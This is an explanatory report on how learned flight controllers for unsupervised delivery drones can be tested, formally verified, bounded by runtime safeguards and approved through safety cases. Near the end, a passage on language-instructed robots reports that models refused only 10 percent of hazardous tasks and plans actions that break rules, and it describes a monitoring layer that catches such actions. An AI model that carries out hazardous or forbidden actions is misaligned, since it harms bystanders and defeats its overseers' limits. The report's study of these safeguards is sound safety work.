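With 500 crashes, the estimate is precise to within about 9 percent, which would take about 5 million flights in ordinary simulation. But if strong gusts hit one flight in 500, the true rate is twice the estimate. Testers may also have emphasised the wrong hazard. Each simulated flight without a gust has a weight of about 2, so a single crash on such a flight would triple the estimate.

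Testers also have to decide when they have searched enough. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which activating more of a network's neurons did not necessarily expose more faults. They recommend checking which combinations of objects, positions and conditions the tests have covered. This seems more useful to someone approving a drone than counting activated neurons.

### Fuzzing a search-and-rescue drone

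In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) fuzz-tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their own research group had developed over eight years. A mission program controls when the drone takes off, hovers or flies on. The autopilot beneath that program has its own flight modes, and a pilot with a handheld transmitter can change the mode at any time. These layers can conflict even when each works correctly on its own.

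The fuzzer SaFUZZ waited for a chosen stage of the flight, then sent a command after a random delay. Some tests added wind, poor satellite positioning or compass interference. The oracle was a decision tree that took about six hours to build, plus an hour or two for later corrections.

SaFUZZ ran 11,160 simulated flights in 248 hours on one computer, and 77 ended in failure. The team grouped similar failures and ran more tests around them, which left 11 distinct cases. The system's lead architect helped sort these into seven faults in how the drone changed modes, one autopilot fault and three false alarms. The false alarms occurred because the test oracle did not account for the autopilot treating different commands as the same mode.

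One fault could prevent the pilot from taking over during take-off. The drone ignored every command to switch to manual control in the first second, 65 percent of those sent between one and five seconds, and none sent later. Even an alert supervisor could not have taken over to rescue a bad take-off in that first second.

The team ran SaFUZZ on a January 2024 version of the software, then checked which of the eight faults the developers had found by themselves over the next 18 months. The developers had found one, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This is good evidence that fuzzing can find faults that ordinary testing misses, although it comes from a single system tested by the group that built it.

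Chambers and colleagues then tried to reproduce six of the faults with a real six-rotor drone, and four appeared. In one of these flights, the drone kept switching between landing and flying on, and the pilot had to save it from a crash. The two faults that did not appear both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone is supposed to stay inside. The real drone responded to the pilot's commands, so the simulator had apparently modeled the geofence incorrectly. With only six attempts, the share of simulated faults that also occur on the real drone could plausibly be from about 22 to 96 percent.

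SaFUZZ tests the written logic around the controller, not a learned policy. The same search could work on a learned policy, but the oracle would be harder to write, because checking whether a drone is hovering when it should be is easier than checking whether it noticed a cable it should have noticed.

### Pilots who make mistakes

*HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024), an earlier tool from the same group, looks for design faults that turn ordinary human mistakes into accidents. The paper describes a flight in which a drone crossed a geofence and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not specified what the drone should do at the boundary and had left the throttle slightly too high.

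HIFuzz tests in three stages, each more realistic and more expensive than the one before. In the first, software simulates both the pilot and the drone. The team tested 700 of about 160,000 possible combinations this way, then chose 29 to repeat with a person using a real transmitter to control the simulated drone. Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 outcomes problematic. In three tests, the pilot pressed the switch meant to stop the motors. One drone landed immediately, one flew home, and one crashed after its autonomous software and the pilot competed for control.

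Involving people helped to explain the throttle problem. The autopilot required the throttle to be fully down before take-off, but a safe takeover required it to be in the middle. Pilots supervising several take-offs at once often left it in slightly the wrong position. The researchers concluded that a reminder would not be enough, so they changed the software to allow take-off with the throttle in the middle. When they published, only one test had reached the third stage, a real flight. It confirmed that a fix worked, which is encouraging, but most of the 19 problems had not been tested in the air.

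### What the simulator leaves out

The same drones had a take-off bug that troubled the team for several months. It appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. If the simulator had reproduced the bug at the same rate, the chance of 30 successful simulated take-offs in a row would have been only 1 percent. More simulation would not have helped, because the simulator did not include whatever caused the bug.

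Camera errors left a similar gap in the racing simulator of Bahnam and colleagues, which predicted crash rates poorly. They varied the simulated drone's physical properties by up to 30 percent, but a wider range would probably not have closed the gap, because the real drone finished its fastest lap even though some forces and motor speeds went beyond that range. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and a knock or a repair could change its angle. The team then had to fly a slower lap and recalculate the angle from the images. A simulator that always keeps the camera at the angle the software assumes cannot reproduce crashes caused by a change in that angle.

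The central weakness of all the search methods is that they miss any failure the simulator cannot produce. Importance sampling can give a very precise crash rate for a simulated city with no thin cables, but the company will learn nothing about cables. Repeating simulated failures with a real drone, as the SaFUZZ team did, exposes false alarms but not these missing failures. To find those, testers have to start with failures from real flights and check whether the simulator reproduces them. If it reproduces only six of the fleet's last ten, a clean simulated record is little evidence that the drones can handle whatever caused the other four.

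### Proving a limit on a network's output

A simulated flight tests one sequence of inputs. But a neural network is only arithmetic, so a program can calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs at once. Here is a very small network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

The inputs could be scaled readings from two height sensors, with y as the size of the difference between them. Each "max" is one neuron, which outputs zero unless its input is positive. An engineer might want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

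The quickest method calculates the range of possible values at each step. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. The method adds the two neurons' largest outputs, which cannot occur together because a and b cannot each be greater than the other.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error:

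if a ≥ b, then y = a − b, which is at most 1

if b ≥ a, then y = b − a, which is at most 1

Every input belongs to at least one case, so y never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 when a is 1 and b is 0. The engineer has therefore proved, without any test flights, that the maximum of y is 1.

Each neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits, so tools avoid splitting where they can. One way is to replace each neuron's bent graph with a straight line above it. For any x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1) / 2. Applying this to both neurons gives:

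y ≤ (a − b + 1) / 2 + (b − a + 1) / 2 = 1

Here a and b cancel, which gives the exact answer without any splitting. In larger networks the lines usually leave some slack, so tools use branch and bound, which splits the problem only where the slack prevents a proof.

### A controller in a feedback loop

A drone's controller affects its own next input, and small errors in the calculated limits can grow at every step. Suppose the drone is within 1 metre of its planned height and its controller always corrects half of the height error:

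next error = error − correction

The error lies between −1 and 1 metre and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that treats them as unrelated calculates that the next error could be as large as 1.5 metres. After ten steps it calculates a maximum error of 58 metres, when the real error is less than a millimetre.

A better program keeps track of the fact that the correction is half the error, so it calculates that the next error is at most 0.5 metres. Any drone that starts within 1 metre is therefore still within 1 metre after a step. The same proof applies to every later step, so the drone stays within 1 metre for the whole flight.

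The annual competition ARCH-COMP tests tools on such feedback problems, while another, VNN-COMP, mainly tests them on what a network does with a single input (Sasaki, 2026). In 2026, four tools attempted ARCH-COMP's 12 problems with neural controllers. Zheng and colleagues also cite a proof of safety properties for a car's emergency braking, which covered a controller trained by reinforcement learning together with a model of the car.

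*Closing the Loop* (2026) found that most of the slack on these feedback problems came from the equations for the machine's motion rather than from the network. In one problem with a 500-neuron controller, only 7 neurons could switch between zero and a positive output in the first pass, so splitting them brought no benefit. The gap between simulation and reality remains because the proof applies only to the equations, so it doesn't cover the effects of a worn propeller if the equations leave them out.

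### What the tools could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The competition's main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, either by proving the required property or by finding an input for which the network violates it (a counterexample).

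The table gives the winner's results on the problems closest to drones and cars.

| What the network should do | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give correct advice for avoiding another aircraft | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Keep a simplified four-rotor drone stable | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Meet requirements for adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Steer a taxiing aircraft within set limits, using generated images | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
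| Judge the distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Recognise an indoor object after a tiny camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Still detect an object after small pixel changes | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Still recognise a traffic sign after pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Problem-setters often choose difficult or faulty cases on purpose, so the counterexamples are not a failure rate for networks in general.

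The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the standard example of success with mathematical proof. Each has 300 neurons and turns five numbers about two aircraft into advice on whether and how to turn. When researchers first attempted these proofs, some took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The 47 counterexamples are also useful because they identify specific situations that engineers can correct or rule out before anyone flies.

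The drone proof covers the controller only in a simplified simulation. The simulated drone moves in two dimensions, and a second neural network approximates its physics.

Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to notice. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that separate software can check. A company should require such a checkable proof, or at least use two unrelated tools, before it replaces flight tests with a proof.

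Rounding can also produce contradictory results. The winner proved 34 of the 50 cruise-control properties, and the runner-up found counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property had both a proof and a counterexample. The rules allow this when the answer depends on an output difference of no more than 0.0001. Engineers can avoid such disputes by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one they need.

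### No formula for "a crane ahead"

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists two current challenges in verifying neural networks: their size and the limited range of properties that tools can express. For a drone with a camera, the limited range of properties looks more serious. The winner of the 2026 competition proved all 18 properties set for an image network with 138 million parameters, but those properties covered only pixel changes to particular photographs.

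The inputs to ACAS Xu are quantities such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so an engineer can describe a dangerous encounter as five ranges of numbers. The inputs from a camera are pixels, but safety requirements concern objects and their positions, as Zheng and colleagues point out. An engineer cannot describe "a crane ahead" as a set of ranges for pixel values. Even the small colour images in the object-detection problems contain 8,112 numbers, and a crane can be yellow or grey, near or far, and in front of cloud or low sun. Ranges wide enough to include every picture of a crane would also include pictures of empty sky.

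Researchers therefore prove properties they can state mathematically, usually that a network's answer for one stored image stays the same when the image changes slightly. In the indoor-object problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers in half a millionth of a second.

An image generator makes it possible to check a more useful property. In the vehicle-distance problems, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The tool can then check every image the generator would produce for a range of distances and backgrounds. This comes closest to a specification of "a crane ahead", but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include a thin boom against the sun if it was never trained to generate one.

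Zheng and colleagues recommend treating perception separately from the rest of the software. For the delivery drone, the perception software might have to report any crane within 100 metres and locate it to within 5 metres. Engineers could then try to prove that planning and control keep the drone clear of every reported crane. They would still have to test perception on real images. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that it misses fewer than one crane in 1,000 would take 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.

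The company would need images of many cranes, but it could collect them with a pilot in charge, and it would not have to repeat the work if it changed only the planner. A fully end-to-end network has no separate output for detecting cranes, so engineers cannot divide the problem this way. Someone who has to approve a drone for unsupervised flight therefore has a good reason to prefer separate stages, even if a single network flies better.

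## Safeguards that override the learned controller during operation

Nobody can yet prove that a camera-based controller will detect every crane, but engineers can limit what the controller can make a drone do. Runtime assurance does this by letting a simpler, checked system override the controller. Unlike the failure detectors described earlier, this system can act without waiting for a supervisor to respond.

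### A complex controller and a simple one

Engineers call the standard design Simplex. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 proposal for upgrading control software safely while the system is in use. Lui Sha, who worked on that proposal, later described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that combines a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. On a delivery drone, the learned controller would normally fly, while the monitor checked its commands, or just the drone's position and speed. Near a limit, the monitor would hand over to the safe controller, which might only brake and hover, so its code would be short enough for an inspector to read.

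ASTM International, a standards body, has written this design into F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard requires two limits. Crossing the inner limit triggers the fallback. The outer limit marks the edge of safety, and if the aircraft crosses it, the safeguard has failed. The gap between the limits must be wide enough for the fallback to work.

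Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard, write that the monitor and fallback software must meet the level of assurance required for the job of the controller it restrains. The company can then update the learned controller with little change to the original approval. That would help the hypothetical delivery fleet, which cannot repeat its full flight test for every update. But the benefit covers only accidents that the safeguard can prevent, and ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor controller.

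### Too late, too early, too often

Engineers have to work out the switching rule for each machine. For a drone flying towards a building, it depends mainly on braking distance. At 20 metres per second, the delivery drone needs 64 metres to stop. In simulations by Borghoff and colleagues, a monitor's veto took effect within about 0.1 seconds, in which this drone would cover 2 metres. To stop 5 metres short of the building:

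switching distance = 64 + 2 + 5 = 71 metres

A supervisor needed 150 metres to make the same stop, with no clearance left at the end. Software therefore has enough room to respond to an obstacle detected 100 metres ahead, but a person does not.

A monitor has to override the learned controller early enough for the drone to stop. In the simulations, the default threshold was 1.5 metres, but the drones needed 4 metres to stop, so they would have hit the building. The researchers raised the threshold to 10 metres, and the drones stopped about 6 metres from the building.

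Switching to a fallback too early is also dangerous, because every fallback carries some risk. One of Amazon's drones crashed in Oregon during a test of its fallback, after descending onto a cart. If the hypothetical fleet's monitor needlessly triggered an immediate landing on 1 percent of flights, it would cause 2,500 unplanned landings a year. If one in 500 of those ended in an accident, the safeguard would cause 5 accidents a year, compared with the fleet's 2 under human supervision.

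One drastic fallback is to end the flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center project in which a cargo drone does this if it leaves its permitted area, so that it can't reach a populated area. This makes sense over empty land, but a false trigger would destroy a working aircraft, as a stray radio command did to a Global Hawk in 1999.

A monitor can also switch back and forth between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. If it took over at 10 metres and handed back control just beyond that, the learned controller could fly at the building again and the drone would jerk to and fro. Borghoff and colleagues' monitor takes over below 10 metres but hands back control only above 12 metres. The handover can also cause a jolt if the two controllers are commanding very different movements, so ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts.

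### A filter that trims commands

Simplex puts one controller or the other in charge, while a safety filter changes the learned controller's command only as much as necessary to keep the machine within its limits. One common type uses a control barrier function, a formula for the safety margin, which is positive when the machine is within its limits and zero at the edge.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 5 metres from a wall:

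h = distance to the wall − 5

The filter lets this margin shrink no faster than k × h, where k is a constant that the engineers choose. A drone flying straight at the wall uses up the margin at its own speed, so:

highest permitted approach speed = k × h

With k set at 0.5 per second, a drone 25 metres from the wall has a margin of 20 metres and may approach at up to 10 metres per second. If the learned controller outputs 15, the filter sends 10, the closest permitted command. An output of 8 passes unchanged. At 15 metres from the wall, the limit is 5 metres per second. The filter does not change motion parallel to the wall.

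If the drone always flies at the limit, its margin beyond the 5-metre minimum distance halves about every 1.4 seconds, from 20 metres to 10, then 5, then 2.5. The margin never reaches zero, so the drone never breaches the minimum, whatever command the learned controller outputs. Engineers can therefore prove this without understanding the network.

The proof assumes that the drone can change speed instantly, which no drone can do. When the drone is 45 metres from the wall, the filter lets it fly at 20 metres per second, but it needs 64 metres to stop from that speed. Even with full braking, it would hit the wall at about 11 metres per second (24 mph).

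The solution is to subtract the braking distance from the margin. If a is the drone's strongest braking, about 3.1 metres per second squared here, then:

h = distance to the wall − 5 − speed² / 2a

The distance to the wall shrinks at the drone's speed. Braking at a rate b shortens the braking distance at a rate of speed × b / a, which restores some of the margin. The rule that h may shrink no faster than k × h becomes:

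speed × (1 − b / a) ≤ k × h

b ≥ a × (1 − k × h / speed)

The filter now sets the drone's minimum braking, and a negative result means no braking is required. The table shows what the minimum would be for a drone flying at 20 metres per second.

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Least braking |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 81 m | None |
| 109 m | 40 m | None, but about to begin |
| 89 m | 20 m | Half strength |
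| 69 m | 0 m | Full strength |

If the margin is not already negative, the filter never commands more braking than the drone can produce. A larger k makes the drone brake later and harder. Engineers can also subtract the 2 metres that the drone travels before the filter responds.

### An F-16 pilot told to break the limits

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a related filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified to test new flight software. The aircraft made five test flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. AI software can fly the X-62, but in these tests a human pilot flew it and deliberately tried to break the filter's limits.

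Most filters of this type calculate the closest permitted command. This one blends the pilot's command with a planned escape, a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the escape immediately, and uses the smallest safety margin along that path as h. Then:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

The value of λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin disappears. Blending requires less computation than finding the closest permitted command, which helps with a system as complex as an aircraft.

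| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Both limits held, with mild bouncing near the floor |
| A geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | Limit held |
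| Geofence, floor and g limits together | Tried repeatedly to break them for 10 minutes | Geofence and floor held, g slightly exceeded |

The aircraft exceeded the g limit because the filter's equations simplify how it responds to commands. Singletary and colleagues suggest capping the command slightly lower. The bouncing was mild chattering, with the pilot pushing down and the filter pushing back. A stronger filter would reduce it but leave the pilot with less control. That loss seems to matter less with a learned controller, which does not need to keep a feel for the aircraft.

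The filter completed all 14 planned tests against a pilot who was trying to defeat it. That is a good result, but with so few tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 19 percent. The equations also ignored wind. The lead author runs 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety software. Earlier tests were closer to the delivery drone's situation. In those, a filter stopped a small four-rotor drone flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it could cross a geofence.

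### When software corrects the pilot

The US Air Force has used an automatic override, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, if the system predicts a crash, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override the system.

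A student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the F-16 dived towards the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began to pull the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness in time to help. A remote supervisor would have had only seconds to notice the dive and take control.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quotes this count and reports that Israel is buying the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives slightly lower figures of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, possibly from an earlier date.

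*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, so the potential benefit is large. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these. Checking that figure requires counting the equipped aircraft that still hit the ground, as well as the pilots saved. Two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in late 2014, but Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the Air Force had only just begun to install the system.

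Before that, test pilots had triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. If all of them succeeded, the zero-failure rule would put the failure rate below about 1 in 530. A drone company could test its fallback the same way, by triggering it on purpose over empty land instead of waiting for its learned controller to fail.

The system's designers also had to prevent needless activations, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interfering. According to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, one of the designers' rules was that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

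ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as an example of runtime assurance and classes the pilot as the "unassured function", which is the learned controller's role on a drone. A licensed pilot may still become disoriented or pass out. Both sets of F-16 flights are evidence against assuming that the person must always be the one who corrects the machine. Software can be the better last check when engineers can define the danger exactly and there are only seconds to act.

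ASTM also allows a person to be the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, backed first by checked software and then by the pilot. They add that test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly use a safety pilot as the fallback for anything unexpected. A company that plans to withdraw its supervisors therefore needs to check whether its design relies on them as a fallback.

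### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for the wall filter assumes that the measured distance is correct. If the perception software overestimates it by 3 metres, the drone may come within 2 metres of the wall instead of 5. Engineers can allow for this by subtracting the largest likely error from h. Zheng and colleagues cite research on statistical limits for perception errors that vary with the situation. These limits would let a filter keep a larger margin in poor light, for example.

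That does not help with a cable that the drone fails to detect. The filter would calculate a large margin and let the drone fly into the cable at full speed, and a Simplex monitor using the same perception software would not trigger. Neither would have prevented the cable strikes in Texas and Michigan unless something on board had detected the cables. Auto GCAS has a similar limit because, according to AFRL, it relies on satellite positioning and a stored terrain map, which would not include a crane put up that morning.

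Giving the monitor its own sensor helps only in the directions that sensor covers. In one of Borghoff and colleagues' simulations, a software fault sent two drones to the same point and they collided, although the monitor was working. Each drone's proximity sensor was a single forward-pointing laser beam, but the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. After the collision, the monitor detected a dangerous tilt, but it could only order the drones to hold position, which does not right an overturned drone.

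Old data can be as harmful as missing data. When the researchers froze the monitor's clock at a plausible time and stopped its sensors, the monitor kept accepting the last readings as current in all ten tests. When the clock was stuck at zero, the monitor rejected every reading as out of date and grounded a healthy drone. The researchers recommend giving the monitor an independent timer.

The filter's equations also have to match the machine. Suppose a heavy parcel reduces the drone's braking by a fifth. From 20 metres per second, it would need 80 metres to stop instead of 64. If it began full braking 69 metres from the wall, where the filter calculates that it can still stop, it would hit at about 7 metres per second (17 mph). The company could measure braking at the start of each flight or assume the braking available with the heaviest parcel and a weak battery.

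The machine also needs a fallback that works from whatever state it is in. A drone that has lost a propeller may not be able to brake or hover, and a walking robot falls over if the safeguard cuts its power. ASTM requires designers to work out the conditions in which both the monitor and the fallback are effective, and to use the system only in those conditions. If a drone's monitor works only in daylight and its fallback only in winds below 20 mph, the company can rely on the safeguard only when both conditions hold. The company can calculate its operating limits this way.

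Finally, the override has to reach the motors. Borghoff and colleagues simulated a drone whose control software had been tampered with and flew it at a building. When they relied on that software to carry out the monitor's veto, it did not do so, and the drone crashed in all ten tests. When a separate program blocked the unsafe commands, there were no crashes in ten tests. Operators can also turn a safeguard off, as Uber did with the Volvo's emergency braking before the fatal crash in Tempe.

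### Filters for missions and instructions

A drone that avoids every obstacle can still fly over a crowded playground or run out of battery before it gets home. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extended the filter to such problems in a driving simulator. Its monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would lead to a collision, a restricted area or a point from which the car could no longer finish its trip. The car then slows down and stays in its lane.

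They gave the car's route planner faults that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste fuel, and ran each method 108 times.

| Safeguard | Missions completed | Restricted-area violation rate | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Another collision-avoidance method | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
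| Mission-level monitor | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The Simplex safeguard detected none of the mission faults because its rules did not cover them. With the method that intervened most often, the vehicle completed no more missions than it did without a safeguard. Even the mission-level monitor failed in 27 percent of runs. A safeguard can reject a bad route without finding a good one, and a car that slows down in its lane may still miss its checkpoint.

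Robots that take instructions in ordinary language need a broader check, since a language model may plan an action that breaks a rule without hitting anything. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, cite a benchmark in which even the most cautious model refused only 10 percent of hazardous tasks. They propose a separate software layer with written rules about what the robot may do in each place. The software checks every action before it starts, monitors it while it runs, and can stop it, undo it or call a person.

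In 1,000 simulated trials, this layer stopped 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. Methods that only checked actions beforehand did equally well, but they detected none of the problems that arose later, while this layer detected 61.3 percent. When conditions changed during an action, the robot continued unsafely 22.2 percent of the time with the layer and every time without it.

These improvements are useful, but they are success rates measured in simulation, whereas the wall filter has a proof. A robot that attempted one forbidden action a day would still carry one out about every 26 days. A similar proof is difficult here because engineers can write a formula for the distance to a wall but not for whether an object is safe to hand to a child.

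Zheng and colleagues recommend against letting large AI models control a machine directly. Instead, the models would help describe the scene and suggest plans, and a Simplex safeguard would restrain whichever controller carried out those plans. For example, a delivery company could let a language model interpret "leave it by the back door" while the barrier filter limits how fast the drone approaches the house. If the model picked the wrong door, the filter would not correct the mistake, but it would keep the drone from hitting any wall its sensors detected.

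## The safety case and the rules for approval

Test flights, mathematical proofs and onboard safeguards each support part of a decision to remove human supervisors. A safety case combines them in one structured argument, which the operating company writes and a reviewer checks for flaws. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Companies now also write them for railways, military aircraft and driverless cars.

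Every safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also states the remaining doubts.

### A case for flying without supervisors

For the hypothetical delivery fleet, a claim specific enough to check would be that the unsupervised fleet will have no more than 4 accidents per 100,000 flight hours while running a named version of its software within its operating limits. A claim such as "our drones are safe on their own" is too vague to check.

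One possible argument is that new safeguards now do every useful job the supervisors did. Based on the replayed interventions, the fleet would have about 13 accidents a year without supervisors. The target allows 2, so the new safeguards have to prevent about 11.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The supervised fleet is a fair benchmark | Flight log | Two accidents give only a rough rate |
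| Perception reports cranes, cables and people in time | Records of the training data; tests on new images; flights with a pilot in charge | Thin cables, low sun, objects nobody photographed |
| Planning and control keep clear of whatever perception reports | Proof, fuzzing, a barrier filter | A heavy parcel weakens the braking |
| A drone that cannot continue comes down safely | Fallbacks triggered on purpose over empty land | A drone that has lost a propeller may not be able to steer |
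| New safeguards replace the useful interventions | The 400 logged interventions, replayed without a supervisor | The simulator may draw clearly what the real camera missed |
| The claim stays true after approval | Accident and near-miss reports; tests of each update | One update can invalidate the earlier evidence |

Perception is the weakest part of the safety case, because the proof, the barrier filter and the replays all depend on it. If the drone cannot see cables, all three fail together, although they look like separate supports in the table. A survey of each garden before the first delivery would help more than another proof, because it does not rely on the drone's camera.

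### How reviewers attack a case

A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case. A reviewer might find a flight within the operating limits that ends in a crash, which refutes the safety claim directly if such flights are common enough. Or the reviewer might show that some of the evidence is wrong, for example because the simulator draws cables too thick.

It is often most useful for a reviewer of a safety case to question whether the evidence supports the claim. At Tolleson, even a correct early-morning scan of the rooftops could not show that the route was still clear almost three hours later, when the first drone hit the crane. A reviewer without knowledge of neural networks could have found this gap by asking how long a scan stays valid.

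Small doubts also add up. A reviewer who is 95 percent sure of each of the six parts in the table could face a 30 percent chance that at least one is false. The chance is lower if the doubts overlap, as the ones about perception do, but then one mistake can make several parts false.

The most serious criticism is that companies write safety cases to persuade. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years.

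Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She would have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe. Her warning clearly applies to a company that will save wages if its safety case succeeds. It is a weaker argument for returning to a fixed checklist, because nobody has a proven one for learned controllers. A regulator could instead have someone outside the company write the case against approval, and require the company to state in advance which observations would end the approval.

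UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is meant to make omissions in a safety case visible. It lists many topics that the case must cover or explain leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. Its third edition came out in 2023. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco power cut, led the drafting. The standard sets no acceptable accident rate, so a company can follow it and still choose a poor target. But the company must test the case's assumptions with measurements in service. For the delivery fleet, one such measurement could be the share of surveyed cables that the drones fail to detect.

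### Why checking line by line does not work

Aviation already has a strict way to approve software. Under DO-178C, the standard for software on airliners, engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and all the code back to a requirement. They also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. This method would suit the rule on Amazon's older drone, which registered a landing only if two of three sensors detected one, because an inspector could find the rule in the code and check all eight combinations of sensor readings.

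A trained network has no such rule to find, and measuring test coverage does not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. They add that engineers train networks on powerful computers and run them on small ones in the aircraft, which can introduce subtle differences. All three work for aerospace companies that want approval for such software, but their account of the problem is hard to dispute.

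### What learning assurance requires instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance, in which inspectors examine how engineers chose the data, trained the network and tested it.

The first requirement is data that cover the operating limits. Suppose the delivery drone has to recognise a clear garden in four seasons, three kinds of light and five types of ground, with four possibilities overhead (nothing, a cable, a branch or an awning). That makes 240 combinations. A collection of 24,000 images averages 100 per combination, but it may include none of a cable above snow at dusk. The company has to find such gaps and either fill them or tighten its operating limits.

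The company then has to show that the network generalises, meaning that it performs well on data it was not trained on. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants a limit on the error that engineers can state as a number. One simple limit, at 95 percent confidence, uses n independent test images:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3 / 2n)

If the network gets 1 percent of 10,000 new images wrong, its true error rate is at most about 2.2 percent. This bound holds for any network, but the test images have to be independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the real flights. A set of 10,000 video frames from ten flights does not meet the independence requirement.

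Finally, the company has to keep monitoring after approval, because gardens, weather and cameras change. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking how a company would detect declining performance or a shift in the data the system receives. EASA also wants recorded data for investigating accidents. Such records might have shown whether the Amazon drones' cameras registered the crane.

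The University of York's AMLAS method (2021) turns this kind of evidence into part of a safety case. It has six stages, from defining the network's safety role to checking it in the finished machine, with a template argument for each. It would suit the perception part of the fleet's case, but it fits a controller trained by reinforcement learning less well because it is designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples.

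### What was still unfinished in December 2026

Neither EASA nor the main aviation standards bodies had finished rules for a learned controller that flies without human supervision. EASA sorts AI into levels by the human's role. At level 2, the software acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it acts with little or no real-time human intervention. Removing the supervisor from a delivery drone would probably move it from level 2 to level 3.

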